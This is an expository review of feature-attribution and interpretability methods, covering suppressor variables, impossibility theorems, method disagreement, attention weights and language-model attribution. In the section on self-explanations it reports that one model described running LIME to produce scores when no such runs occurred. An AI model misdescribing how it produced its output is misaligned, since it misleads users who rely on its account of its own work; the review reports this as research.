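Haufe and colleagues argue that explanation methods should have the statistical association property, which means giving importance only to features that are statistically associated with the true answer. They list methods that violate it, including gradients, integrated gradients, relevance propagation, LIME and SHAP, although for Shapley values the result can depend on how the method fills in absent features. The list draws on work that includes *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023). It also includes the faithfulness test that deletes pixels, because deleting a suppressor changes the output too.

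Their argument starts from how people want to use explanations. A doctor might reject a good model because it highlights a feature unrelated to the disease. An auditor might see a high attribution for sex and suspect discrimination, when the model only uses sex to correct another measurement. A scientist might mistake a suppressor for a new cause of disease. In each case, the user assumes that a highlighted feature is informative, so a method that highlights suppressors will mislead them.

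The opposing argument is that an attribution should describe the model. In the diabetes example, setting the second patient's carbohydrates to 0 changes the score from 0 to 1. A hospital that often recorded breakfasts incorrectly would need to know this, but an explanation that gave carbohydrates no importance would hide it. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) calls importance "inherently subjective" and requires only that it be related to predictive power. Suppressors meet that requirement because they improve predictions.

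Checking each feature separately would also miss features that are informative only in combination, such as the two coins. Martin and Haufe accept this objection. Their alternative, cc-Shapley, still considers features together, but it treats the other features as if someone had set their values rather than observed them. If someone sets the glucose reading to 125, the reading no longer depends on breakfast or diabetes, so breakfast gives no information about diabetes, and cc-Shapley assigns carbohydrates no importance.

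This solution requires knowing what causes what, which the data alone generally can't establish. It is also defined in terms of the true diagnosis, not a particular model's score, so if a hospital's model subtracted twice as much for breakfast as it should, cc-Shapley values for the diagnosis wouldn't reveal the mistake.

Haufe and colleagues are right that an attribution can't support the conclusions people often draw from it, but making it ignore suppressors would make it less accurate about the model. A developer can instead check separately whether a feature is associated with the label and whether the model uses it. In the horse dataset, counting the tags shows that they are associated with horses, and editing the pictures shows that the classifier uses them. To tell that the tag is a bad clue, the developer also has to know that it came from the source of the photographs and that other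 pictures of horses won't have it.

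## What can and cannot be concluded from an attribution

People usually want an attribution so they can draw a further conclusion from it. A refused applicant who sees a high number next to utilization may conclude that paying down her cards would get her the loan. A lender who sees delinquency at the top of the list may conclude that it was the main reason for the refusal. Researchers have proved that both conclusions have limits, even if the software has calculated every number correctly.

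### From a high attribution to the effect of a change

Bilodeau and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, examined what attributions reveal about changes to an input. They consider someone who sees only the attributions for one input. From these, the person must answer a yes-or-no question about how the model behaves near that input, such as whether lowering one feature would lower the score. Their main theorem, which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in 2024, has three premises:

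- The attribution method is complete and linear, as SHAP and integrated gradients are.
- The model could be any member of a fairly rich class, such as neural networks.
- At least part of the reference lies outside the neighbourhood that the question is about.

Under these premises, no rule for turning attributions into answers can be guaranteed to beat guessing. The rule's lowest chance of being right among models where the correct answer is "yes", plus its lowest chance among models where the correct answer is "no", is at most 1. Tossing a coin and ignoring the attributions also gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

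The two loan versions have the same Shapley values, (2, 2, 3, 2.5), but with the refusal limit at 6 points, lowering utilization gets the applicant her loan only in the "both" version. Suppose a rule, given these four numbers, answers "yes, it would help" 80% of the time. It is then right 80% of the time in the "both" version and 20% of the time in the "either" version. Whatever percentage the rule uses, its two accuracy rates add up to 100%. The theorem concerns features that vary continuously, so the loan file, with its yes-or-no factors, only illustrates it.

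### Building models that share an attribution

The proof constructs models that have the same attributions but behave differently near the input. One feature is enough to see how. Suppose utilization is a percentage, the applicant is at 80%, the reference is 0%, and the question is about the range from 70% to 90%. These models draw straight lines between the scores shown:

| Model | Score at 0% | At 70% | At 80% | At 90% | Attribution | Effect of lowering utilization to 70% |
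|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | Score falls by 1 |
| Flat | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | No change |
| Falling | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Score rises by 1 |

Utilization is the only feature, so by completeness its attribution is 2 in every model. Someone who sees only this number can't tell which model it came from.

The construction extends to more features because of linearity. If a score is a sum of separate terms, one for each feature, SHAP and integrated gradients credit each feature with the change in its own term, so each term can bend in the same way without affecting the others. If the reference is a set of applicants instead of a single one, the average score over that set must also stay the same. Adjusting the curve outside the 70% to 90% range achieves this, but only if some reference applicants fall outside that range.

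Whether an attribution shows the effect of a change depends on the model and the reference. If the model were known to be linear, an attribution of 2 for a difference of 80 percentage points in utilization would mean that each point adds 0.025, so lowering utilization by ten points would lower the score by 0.25. If the reference were the applicant's own file with utilization at 70%, the attribution would equal the difference in score between the two files. A complete method can therefore show an applicant the effect of one particular change, but when only one feature changes, running the model twice and subtracting gives the same result.

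An attribution of zero also doesn't prove that a model ignores a feature. A model could give the same score at 0% and 80% utilization, so that utilization gets an attribution of zero, even though the score rises steeply around 80%. This matters to developers looking for spurious features, which go with the right answer in the training data but not in general. Bilodeau and colleagues show that their result also applies to this task, so a zero for a watermark doesn't guarantee that a network ignores watermarks.

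### Worst cases and trained models

The theorem describes the worst case, and the class of models it covers includes ones that nobody would get by training on real data. If the outputs of most lenders' models rise steadily with utilization, a high attribution for utilization is good evidence that lowering it would help. This is consistent with the theorem because the evidence comes partly from what people know about lenders' models, not from the attribution alone.

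Bilodeau and colleagues also tested the methods on eight datasets. They reported the results as curves showing how many correct "yes" answers a method gives for each rate of false ones. SHAP and integrated gradients were often close to guessing, while plain gradients and LIME did better on tabular data. These results weaken the objection that the methods do poorly only on specially constructed models, but they also show that not every attribution method fails this way.

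The theorem doesn't cover gradients and LIME, because neither is complete. For the gradient, a positive guarantee follows from basic calculus. Suppose the slope of the score changes by at most *L* when a feature changes by 1. A step of size δ then changes the score by

slope × δ, with an error of at most *L*δ²/2

If the slope is 3 and *L* is 10, a step of 0.1 raises the score by between 0.25 and 0.35, but a step of 1 could change it by anything from −2 to +8. Unless the slope is zero, the gradient shows which way the score will move for a small enough step. It may not help an applicant who is considering a large change, such as paying off a card in full.

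### Running the model instead

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then running the model on inputs that answer it. They found that this simple approach can outperform many complex attribution methods. In the loan example, it takes one run per factor to find out what removing that factor would do:

| Factor removed | Shapley value | New score, "both" version | New score, "either" version |
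|---|---|---|---|
| Short history | 2 | 5.5 (approved) | 9.5 |
| High utilization | 2 | 5.5 (approved) | 9.5 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 7 | 7 |

In the "either" version, removing any one factor is not enough, but removing both the delinquency and the inquiries lowers the score to 4. An exact Shapley calculation already runs the model on all sixteen combinations of factors, so the results contain the answer to the applicant's question before the software averages them.

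*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) bases explanations on this kind of query, scoring each feature by the probability that a person could get the decision they want by changing it. If every factor could be removed, history and utilization would score 1 in the "both" version and the other two would score 0. The paper calls highlighted features "reasons without recourse" when people can change them without getting closer to approval. The delinquency, which ranks first by Shapley value, is a similar case.

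Querying the model also works for features with many possible values. If 5% of the changes an applicant could make would reverse the refusal, testing 60 random changes would find at least one of them more than 95% of the time. Querying is harder for photographs, because the changes that matter may be a tiny share of all possible changes.

Someone also has to decide which changes are realistic. An applicant can't lengthen a credit history overnight, and the model may respond strangely to a file unlike any in its training data. A query also tests only what someone thought to test. Nobody had thought to check the copyright tag in the horse photographs until the heat maps highlighted it.

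### When methods disagree

A lender who treats the top-ranked feature as the main reason for a decision has a problem if another attribution method ranks a different feature first. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Twenty-two said they almost always use several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed.

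The data scientists said two explanations disagreed if they had different top features (21 people), gave a top feature opposite signs (19), put the top features in a different order (18) or reversed the order of two features of particular interest, such as salary and credit score (16). They did not count a difference in the numbers alone as disagreement, and 24 of them said that numbers from different methods aren't directly comparable.

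Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top *k* features that two explanations have in common. In the "both" version of the loan example, removal effects and Shapley values have a feature agreement of 0 for the top two features, because one method ranks history and utilization highest and the other ranks delinquency and inquiries highest. In the "either" version, it is 1. All of these attributions are exact, so low agreement doesn't mean that either explanation contains an error.

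Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four datasets and several types of model, and found that the methods often disagreed. Sarpong and Commey report that the median rank correlations in this study were below 0.5, even between methods widely treated as interchangeable. Krishna and colleagues also showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, the data scientists either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they didn't know how to resolve the conflict.

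One interviewee described two explanations of a loan refusal. In the first, a bankruptcy counted towards refusal, and in the second it counted against refusal. The interviewee said the prediction could be trusted with the first explanation but not the second. This judges whether the model is sound by how plausible the explanation is. Yet a feature can get either sign from the same formula, as short history did when LIME's width changed.

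Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement between two attribution methods is informative only if both use the same reference, treatment of absent features and set of altered inputs. They suggest first checking that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features, then comparing how they fill in what is absent. A plain gradient and KernelSHAP fail this check because they measure different things, so they need not agree. A method that ranks the features differently on each run, with all its settings fixed, is more worrying.

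*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. Developers can then choose how much disagreement to accept. Since all the main methods agree about a linear model, greater agreement could mean the model has become simpler near its inputs, which would make it easier to explain. But agreement doesn't prove that an explanation is right. Two methods that both use a black reference will give a black object no credit, even if the model relied on it.

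### When the model is retrained

Using only one method avoids these conflicts, but its ranking can still change when the lender retrains the model. Training usually involves random choices, such as a network's initial weights, and a number called the seed determines them. In *Signal or noise?*, researchers trained networks with different seeds to classify electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). All the networks performed well, but the average correlation between their attribution maps was only 0.52. It was 0.57 even for the simple task of recognizing a normal rhythm.

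The researchers compare this with the principle that functionally equivalent models should have similar attributions. But equally accurate networks aren't necessarily equivalent, because they may respond differently to the same recording. The maps may therefore have changed because the networks did. The result is a stronger objection to using one network's map to discover signs of heart disease, as the researchers also point out. They add that a map shows only where something matters. If it highlights the T wave, a bump late in each heartbeat, the network could be using the wave's height, shape or end time.

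Attributions can differ even between models that make the same predictions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares SHAP values across such models and traces the differences to the type of model.

Two models can give every applicant the same score and still have different attributions. The duplicate delinquency flags from two credit bureaus, *a* and *b*, always match, so a model that scores 3*a* and a model that scores 3*b* give identical results. With a reference of zeros, the attributions for a flagged applicant are (3, 0) for the first model and (0, 3) for the second. Both are correct, and which model training produces may depend only on the random seed.

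### Faithful, stable and total

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turned this observation into a theorem about correlated features. They consider rankings with three properties:

- Faithful: the ranking agrees with the importance that each trained model gives the features.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every retrained model.
- Total: the ranking decides every pair of features, without ties.

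They call the last property "complete", but it has nothing to do with attributions adding up to the score. The theorem is that no ranking can have all three properties. The argument has four steps:

1. For two correlated features, there is a trained model that gives the first feature more importance and another that gives the second more.
2. A total ranking must put one of them higher. Suppose it is the first.
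3. A stable ranking then puts the first feature higher for both models.
4. This contradicts the model that gives the second feature more importance, so the ranking isn't faithful to that model.

Caraker and colleagues verified the proof with Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments. The argument starts with two features that carry nearly the same information. A model can rely on either, and chance can decide which. If the features are exactly interchangeable and the training procedure treats them alike, each has a 50% chance of being the one the model relies on more.

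The paper's definition of faithfulness contains a slip. The definition requires the ranking to reproduce every difference in importance within a model. No ranking could then be faithful to two models with opposite orders, even if it allowed ties, so the argument would not need totality. The argument needs all three properties only if a faithful ranking may report a tie but never reverse a model's order. The remedy Caraker and colleagues propose relies on this weaker meaning.

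They also misdescribe the earlier theorem, writing that Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity "cannot coexist". In fact, Bilodeau and colleagues name SHAP and integrated gradients as methods that have both properties, and their theorem limits what anyone can infer from such methods. The two results don't overlap much, because the earlier one concerns a single model and changes to its input, while the later one concerns a single ranking for several models.

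### How often rankings flip

Correlation between features doesn't by itself make their importance ranking unstable. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 models on a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, many of which measure the size of the same cells. They ranked the features by the average size of their SHAP values over many patients. Two measures of cell size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in 48% of comparisons, but another pair with a correlation of 0.82 swapped in only 2%, because one feature was clearly more important. Among 32,581 loans from LendingClub, none of the three correlated pairs was unstable.

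Some of the instability could come from SHAP's sampling rather than from the models. To check, Caraker and colleagues ran KernelSHAP 20 times on a single neural network trained on the breast cancer data, with different background samples. For 47 of the 435 pairs of features, the order flipped in more than 10% of cases. Across 20 retrained networks, this happened for 380 pairs, so most of the instability came from retraining.

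Their survey of 77 public datasets is the broadest evidence. They trained 20 tree-based models on each dataset with different seeds and looked at pairs of features with a correlation above 0.5. They called a dataset unstable if, for at least one such pair, the less common order of the two features appeared in more than 10% of the models (at least three of the 20). By this standard, 52 of the datasets (68%) were unstable.

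The paper's introduction describes this result as the "most important feature" changing in 68% of datasets, but the survey didn't measure that. It counted a dataset as unstable even if the only pair of features that flipped was at the bottom of the ranking.

Caraker and colleagues call 68% conservative because 20 models are too few to detect many borderline pairs. But the figure could also be too high. They calculate that a pair that truly flips only 5% of the time has a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold. If a dataset had 20 such pairs and they behaved independently, the chance that at least one crossed would be 79%. This may partly explain why 93% of the datasets with 20 or more features were unstable, compared with 35% of the smaller ones.

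The survey also concerns overall rankings, whereas a refused applicant needs the ranking for her own file. Unstable overall rankings don't imply unstable individual ones, although Caraker and colleagues argue that individual rankings are at least as unstable on average. Suppose income leads debt by about 10 points for half the applicants and trails it by about 10 for the other half, and retraining shifts each gap by up to a point in a random direction. Income and debt are then equally likely to rank higher overall after retraining, but their order stays the same for every applicant.

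A simulation gives more direct evidence about individuals. Caraker and colleagues generated 10,000 loan applications with eight features, five of which were correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus. They trained 25 models and found 6,602 refused applicants. For 43.2% of these applicants, the top reason for refusal depended on the model. The simulation shows that the problem can be serious for individuals, but its high share of overlapping features makes it a poor guide to how often real lenders would encounter the problem.

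### Does an average explain the model in use?

Caraker and colleagues propose a remedy called DASH, which trains many models with different seeds and averages the size of each feature's SHAP values across them. Interchangeable features then have the same expected importance. Their averages over a limited number of models will rarely be equal, so a statistical test checks whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. If it isn't, the features count as tied.

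In their simulated data, averaging over 25 models made flips between correlated features rare. In the breast cancer data, however, the flip rate for the pair with a correlation of 0.98 fell only from 44.8% with single models to 29.8% with averages of 25. The paper reports that it fell to zero with averages of 50, but there were only 50 models, so each average probably included all of them, which would make the averages identical. Reducing this pair's flip rate to 5% would take about 120 models, according to the researchers' own formula.

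Even a perfectly stable average may misdescribe the model that made the decision. In the example of the two bureaus, averaging the attributions (3, 0) and (0, 3) gives each flag 1.5, so they appear equally important. But suppose the lender uses the model that scores 3*a*. If the first bureau recorded the delinquency by mistake, correcting its flag lowers the applicant's score by 3, while correcting the second bureau's flag changes nothing.

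Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that the average describes what models of this type tend to learn, not what one model has learned. For debugging a model in use, they advise reporting its own SHAP values alongside the average, with a warning about instability. They also note that a deployed model has a single, reproducible ranking until someone retrains it. A scientist who wants to know which measurements are associated with cancer can reasonably demand stability, because a result that depends on the random seed doesn't describe the disease. But when an applicant is refused, only one model made the decision, and if a retrained model would rely on different factors, a faithful explanation of the retrained model's decision should change too.

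## Highlighting words in the input of a language model

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, whereas a loan model gives each applicant a single score. At each step, the language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, converts the logits into probabilities, and uses them to select the next token. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the calculation. An attribution explains the selection of one token, so explaining a whole reply requires one attribution for each token.

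A 200-token reply to a 1,000-token prompt therefore has 200,000 attribution scores for the prompt alone. Each token in the reply also depends on the reply tokens before it, which adds another 19,900. Software can make this readable by explaining the reply as a whole. The log-probability of a reply is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so their attributions can be added up too.

The total can miss influence that passes through earlier words in the reply. Suppose someone asks where the Eiffel Tower is and the model answers "Paris, the capital of France". When the model generates "France", it can rely on "Paris", so "Eiffel Tower" may get little credit for "France" even though it led to that word indirectly.

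Words also change each other's meaning. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) gives the example of a negative film review that contains the phrase "very little positive". A highlight on "positive" alone would be puzzling, because the word supports a negative label only when it follows "very little". This resembles the "both" version of the loan example. Long documents often resemble the "either" version. If two passages state the same fact, the model can use either one, so deleting one may not change the output.

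### Attention weights

Most language models contain attention heads, which combine information from different positions in the text. For each position, an attention head computes positive weights that add up to 1, then uses them to average the vectors (lists of numbers) that represent the tokens. Each word can be coloured by its weight, but the colours may not show how much each word influenced the model's output.

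A large attention weight doesn't guarantee a large contribution. Suppose an attention head gives "the" a weight of 0.9 and "terrible" a weight of 0.1, and that each vector is a single number, 0 for "the" and 5 for "terrible". The head's output is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, all of which comes from "terrible". After the first layer, the vector at each position also contains information from other words, so a weight on "the" may reflect information from its neighbours. A large model also has many heads in each layer, each with its own weights.

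### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, made the best-known case against reading attention weights as reasons:

1. If attention weights explain a prediction faithfully, they should agree with other measures of word importance.
2. Very different weights should produce a different prediction. If they don't, they explain the prediction just as well as the original weights.
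3. Neither condition holds consistently.
4. People should therefore not treat standard attention weights as explanations.

The tests mainly used recurrent networks, an older design that processes a text word by word, with one attention layer on top. The average rank correlation between attention weights and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and label. It was higher, from 0.48 to 0.84, in a simpler network that processed each word independently of the others. This suggests that mixing information between words before the attention layer lowers the correlation.

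For the second condition, Jain and Wallace changed the weights and kept the rest of the network fixed. In one film review, "waste" had a large weight and the network's output was 0.01, meaning a negative review. A different set of weights that emphasized "was" gave the same output. Randomly shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the correlation results convincing and focused on the second premise. A network learns the parameters that compute its attention weights together with all its other parameters. Jain and Wallace had searched for new attention weights separately for each review, so they hadn't shown that any trained network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also rejected the idea that a prediction can have only one explanation.

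They also objected that some of the tasks didn't need attention. On one set of news articles, a network that weighted every word equally scored 0.960, where 1 is perfect, and one with learned weights scored 0.964, so changing the weights could hardly have mattered there.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then succeeded in training complete networks to imitate the original predictions while using different attention weights. On film reviews, one network's outputs differed from the original's by only 0.014 on average, although its weights were very different. These weights were less extreme than the ones Jain and Wallace had found, but Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that the result should worry anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation".

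Their last test gave the weights to a simple model that processed each word without its context:

| Weights used by the simple model | Diabetes records | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.888 |
| From the original network | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| From a network trained to have different weights | 0.503 | 0.700 |

The original weights were the most useful, so they weren't arbitrary. On one other medical dataset, however, the imitation's weights worked just as well. The test also shows only that the weights pick out informative words, not that the original network relied on those words.

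The imitation networks are weaker evidence against attention than they first appear. Two networks can make the same predictions for different reasons, like the two loan models that used different bureaus' copies of the same delinquency flag, so each network's attention weights could be a faithful explanation of its own predictions. The low correlations are harder to dismiss, although Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients can't be treated as the correct answer either.

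In *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), Bastings and Filippova see no reason to prefer attention to methods designed for measuring how much each input word mattered, if the goal is to measure this faithfully. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, judged that the debate over attention was unlikely to end soon.

### Current methods and their costs

Relevance propagation passes a score back through a network's layers. Its basic rule divides the score among the terms of a sum, but transformers, the design behind most current language models, need extra rules because their attention heads multiply weights by vectors, and both depend on the text. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds rules for this multiplication and for the softmax function that produces the weights. Explaining each output token takes one forward and one backward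 pass, about as much computation as a gradient.

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) reuses AttnLRP's softmax rule in a method that needs the same amount of computation. The method divides the credit that reaches an attention head between the words whose vectors the head averaged and the words that determined the weights. This addresses a gap in raw attention, which shows the weights but not what caused them. The softmax rule makes the calculation stable but sacrifices completeness. The user also has to choose how to divide the credit, and a different choice can give a different map.

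Jantsch and colleagues compared methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They blanked out tokens and measured the probability of the correct next token. The score below combines tests of sufficiency and comprehensiveness, and higher is better:

| Method | Completing facts | Questions about a passage | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Gradient | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 |
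| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Average attention weights | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

The new method performed best on all three tasks. More surprisingly, a plain average of the attention weights beat integrated gradients on every task and came close to the new method on questions about a passage. This is evidence against assuming that a purpose-built method will always be more faithful than attention, though it doesn't contradict Jain and Wallace, who studied other networks and used a different test. One weakness of the test used here is that it replaces tokens with vectors of zeros, which the model didn't encounter as words in training.

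For long documents, it is more useful to highlight units larger than words. ContextCite, a 2024 method by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, finds which sentences of a source text led to a given statement in the reply. It deletes random sets of sentences, measures how probable the original statement is each time, and fits a sparse linear model to the results, much as LIME does. A few dozen runs can be enough because most statements depend on only a few sentences. If two sentences state the same fact and each is deleted half the time, both are missing from about a quarter of the altered texts, so the method can detect that the pair matters.

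Other removal methods need more computation. Huang and Chan describe Value Zeroing, which needs many runs because it blanks out tokens inside the network, and ReAGent, which uses a second language model to suggest natural replacements for missing words.

### A test that rewarded keeping more words

Deleting words outright can leave text unlike anything in the training data, so some researchers use softer tests. They scale the attributions to between 0 and 1 and treat each one as a probability. In the soft version of sufficiency, a word with an attribution of 0.8 has an 80% chance of staying in the text. The result is 1 if the model's output is the same as for the full text, and 0 if it is no closer to that output than when every word is blank.

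Huang and Chan found a flaw in this procedure. An attribution method that gives high numbers to many words leaves more of the text in place, and this can improve its result even if it ranks the words badly. For film reviews and a Llama model, they found:

| Method | Average number of words kept | Soft sufficiency (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
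| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Gradient | 21 | 0.087 |
| Grad-ELLM (Huang and Chan's method) | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random numbers | 80 | 0.132 |

Random numbers beat every established method in the table, which is strong evidence that the test was unfair.

Huang and Chan correct for this by comparing methods at the same expected amount of text. They raise all of a method's attributions to a power, chosen so that the average equals a target. For example, attributions of 0.8 and 0.4 keep 60% of the words on average. Squaring them gives 0.64 and 0.16, which keep 40%, without changing their ranking. They repeat the test for targets from 5% to 95% and summarize the results as the area under the curve.

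After the correction, random numbers had the worst average for sufficiency on both models tested, Llama and Mistral. No method was clearly best. Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with a form of attention, had the best average for comprehensiveness, the test that removes important words. But its lead on Llama depends entirely on one of the five datasets, a set of yes-or-no questions on which the values were several times larger than on the others. Averaged over the other four, raw attention and Value Zeroing did better than Grad-ELLM.

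The corrected comprehensiveness test still does poorly at separating good attributions from bad ones. On Llama, random numbers averaged 0.779, ahead of attention at 0.768 and Value Zeroing at 0.766. Huang and Chan also found that most methods beat random numbers only when the target was above one half. They couldn't tell whether the methods misplace the most important words or the models need a lot of context.

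### Asking the model what influenced it

A language model can also be prompted to explain its decisions, which takes almost no extra computation. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) compared such explanations with post-hoc methods. The task was to decide whether two database records describe the same thing. For example, records for a Nikon D850 camera and a Nikon D750 should not match.

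They gave ten datasets to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Llama 3.1-8B. Each model had to answer yes or no, give every field or word an importance score, and suggest an edit that would reverse its answer. The instructions didn't specify how to calculate the scores. To test them, Teofili and colleagues ran a deletion test and measured the area under the curve of the models' accuracy:

| | Models' own explanations | Post-hoc methods |
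|---|---|---|
| Area when ranking fields (lower is better) | 0.15–0.32 | below 0.1 |
| Area when ranking words (lower is better) | 0.13–0.31 | below 0.1 |
| Suggested edits to fields that reversed the answer | 63–81% | 82–100% |

The comparison somewhat favours the post-hoc methods. One of them, CERTA, copies values from other records until the answer changes, which explains why all its suggested edits worked, whereas the models had to predict the effects of edits without trying them. The gap still matters to users, because a model's suggested edit to a field failed in roughly a fifth to a third of cases.

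The models' rankings also depended on the prompt. The researchers tried a plain request, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one that included ten worked examples. For Claude and Llama, the rank correlation between rankings from different prompts was often between 0 and 0.5. For ChatGPT-5 it averaged about 0.6.

When Teofili and colleagues asked the models how they had calculated the scores, most of ChatGPT-5's replies described running LIME and quoted its formula. LIME requires many runs on altered inputs, and these runs hadn't happened, though some of the replies described the numbers as "illustrative placeholders". Claude's replies described a rule of thumb based on which fields differed and stated that Claude had not run the full algorithm. Llama's descriptions varied from record to record.

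Claude's explanations were also much less faithful for wrong answers than for right ones under two of the three prompts. This measure is hard to interpret for wrong answers, because removing the features that caused a mistake can raise accuracy, which counts against the explanation. But the same problem applies to the post-hoc methods, and their explanations were almost equally faithful for right and wrong answers.

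Choosing a larger or smaller unit can change the ranking even with a post-hoc method. Teofili and colleagues ranked fields directly with CERTA, then ranked them again by averaging the scores of their words. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.15 for ChatGPT-5 and 0.35 for Claude.

The models' answers can still save work. A hybrid method called ELLMER collects the features that appear most often in a model's answers and runs a post-hoc method on only those. Its explanations were about as faithful as those from post-hoc methods run on all the features. The paper's abstract reports a saving of up to a factor of ten, but its results section reports a factor of ten to a hundred. When the features are fields, ELLMER starts with half of them, so it can succeed even if the model doesn't identify the most important ones precisely.

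### From input words to internal steps

Even a faithful highlight shows only which input words influenced the output, not how the model used them. Suppose a model completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A highlight on "Dallas" and "capital" doesn't show whether the model memorized the answer or first identified Texas and then its capital.

Researchers look for such steps with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a language model's internal values at one layer as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Researchers call these patterns features as well, though they are internal states rather than parts of the input. Ideally, each one has a single recognizable meaning, such as "Texas".

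An attribution graph connects input words, internal features and output words, with numbers for how much each contributed to the next. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic applied this method to the Dallas example and found a path through features related to Texas, a step that highlighting the input could not have revealed. When they replaced those features with ones for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento".

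The graph describes a substitute for the model, in which readable features replace part of the original computation. Any computation the features fail to reproduce appears in the graph as unexplained error. The method also holds the attention weights fixed, so it doesn't explain why the model moved information from one word to another.

The features are uncertain too. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that retraining a sparse autoencoder with another random seed produces different features. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) points out that researchers usually name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. These texts show when the feature is active, but not what it does to the output.

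### Testing SHAP on internal features

Xie and Al-Moubayed tested whether attribution could measure those effects. They used GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, and a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features. They trained small classifiers to predict from these features whether a film review was positive, and used SHAP and other methods to explain the classifiers. Then they changed each of 116 selected features inside GPT-2 and measured how the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" shifted.

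The size of a feature's average SHAP value correlated with the size of its effect at 0.26 for a linear classifier and 0.28 for a small neural network. The signs of the SHAP values didn't reliably predict the direction of the effects for either. SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input agreed much better with each other on the neural network, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80, so agreement between methods was poor evidence that they had found the features that influenced GPT-2.

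SHAP's failure to predict direction is less damaging than it seems. In the linear case, a feature's average SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the difference between its average in the test reviews and its average in the reference reviews. Both sets came from the same collection, so the sign of this difference is mostly chance. The classifier's weights don't depend on this difference, and their correlation with the direction of the effects was 0.41. SHAP values for individual reviews also did better than the averages, although their correlations were only 0.10 to 0.14.

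The test also compares attributions for the classifiers with interventions on GPT-2, and a classifier can rely on information that GPT-2 doesn't use to choose the next word. The results are a good reason not to treat an explanation of such a classifier as an explanation of the language model. They are weaker evidence of whether SHAP explained the classifier accurately.

In another experiment, Xie and Al-Moubayed tested two kinds of edit, using 100 pairs of sentences for each. When they added a clause that expressed an opinion, SHAP ranked a changed internal feature above an unchanged one 79% of the time. When they deleted the one word that carried the opinion, it did so 52% of the time, barely better than chance. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features, which makes each change hard to detect.

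### Language models with built-in attribution

Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, argue that post-hoc methods work poorly because ordinary training does nothing to make explanations valid. They trained a language model, Steerling-8B, with two changes meant to fix this.

During training, the model repeatedly filled in tokens hidden behind a mask symbol, so it learned to treat the symbol as missing information. Replacing a word with this symbol to test its influence therefore gives the model a familiar kind of input, unlike the blanks and zeros used in many other tests.

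The second change is a layer of concepts just before the output. Madsen and colleagues labelled their training text with more than 33,000 concepts, such as topics and tones, and trained the model to recognize them. The layer expresses the model's internal state as a sum of these named concepts, a larger set of unnamed ones and a remainder. The final step is linear, so the logit for each token divides exactly:

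logit = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

For example, a token's logit of 5 might be the sum of 3 from named concepts, 1.5 from unnamed ones and 0.5 from the remainder. Changing a concept's activation at this layer changes the logit by exactly the amount the attribution implies. Because the model uses these concepts to produce its output, we don't need a sparse autoencoder to recover them afterwards.

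The explanation is exact only for the final step. An ordinary transformer with billions of parameters still determines which concepts become active. The concepts' names can also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender, so its label would be misleading even though its contribution would be correct. Their measure of how much the concepts explain includes both named and unnamed concepts, so a high value doesn't guarantee that a person can read most of the explanation.

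The loss in performance was modest. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score was within about 10% of the scores of similarly sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In smaller models, adding the concept layer caused only a small, fixed shift in how performance improved with computing power. This weakens the claim that a readable model must be much less accurate, although only part of this model is readable.

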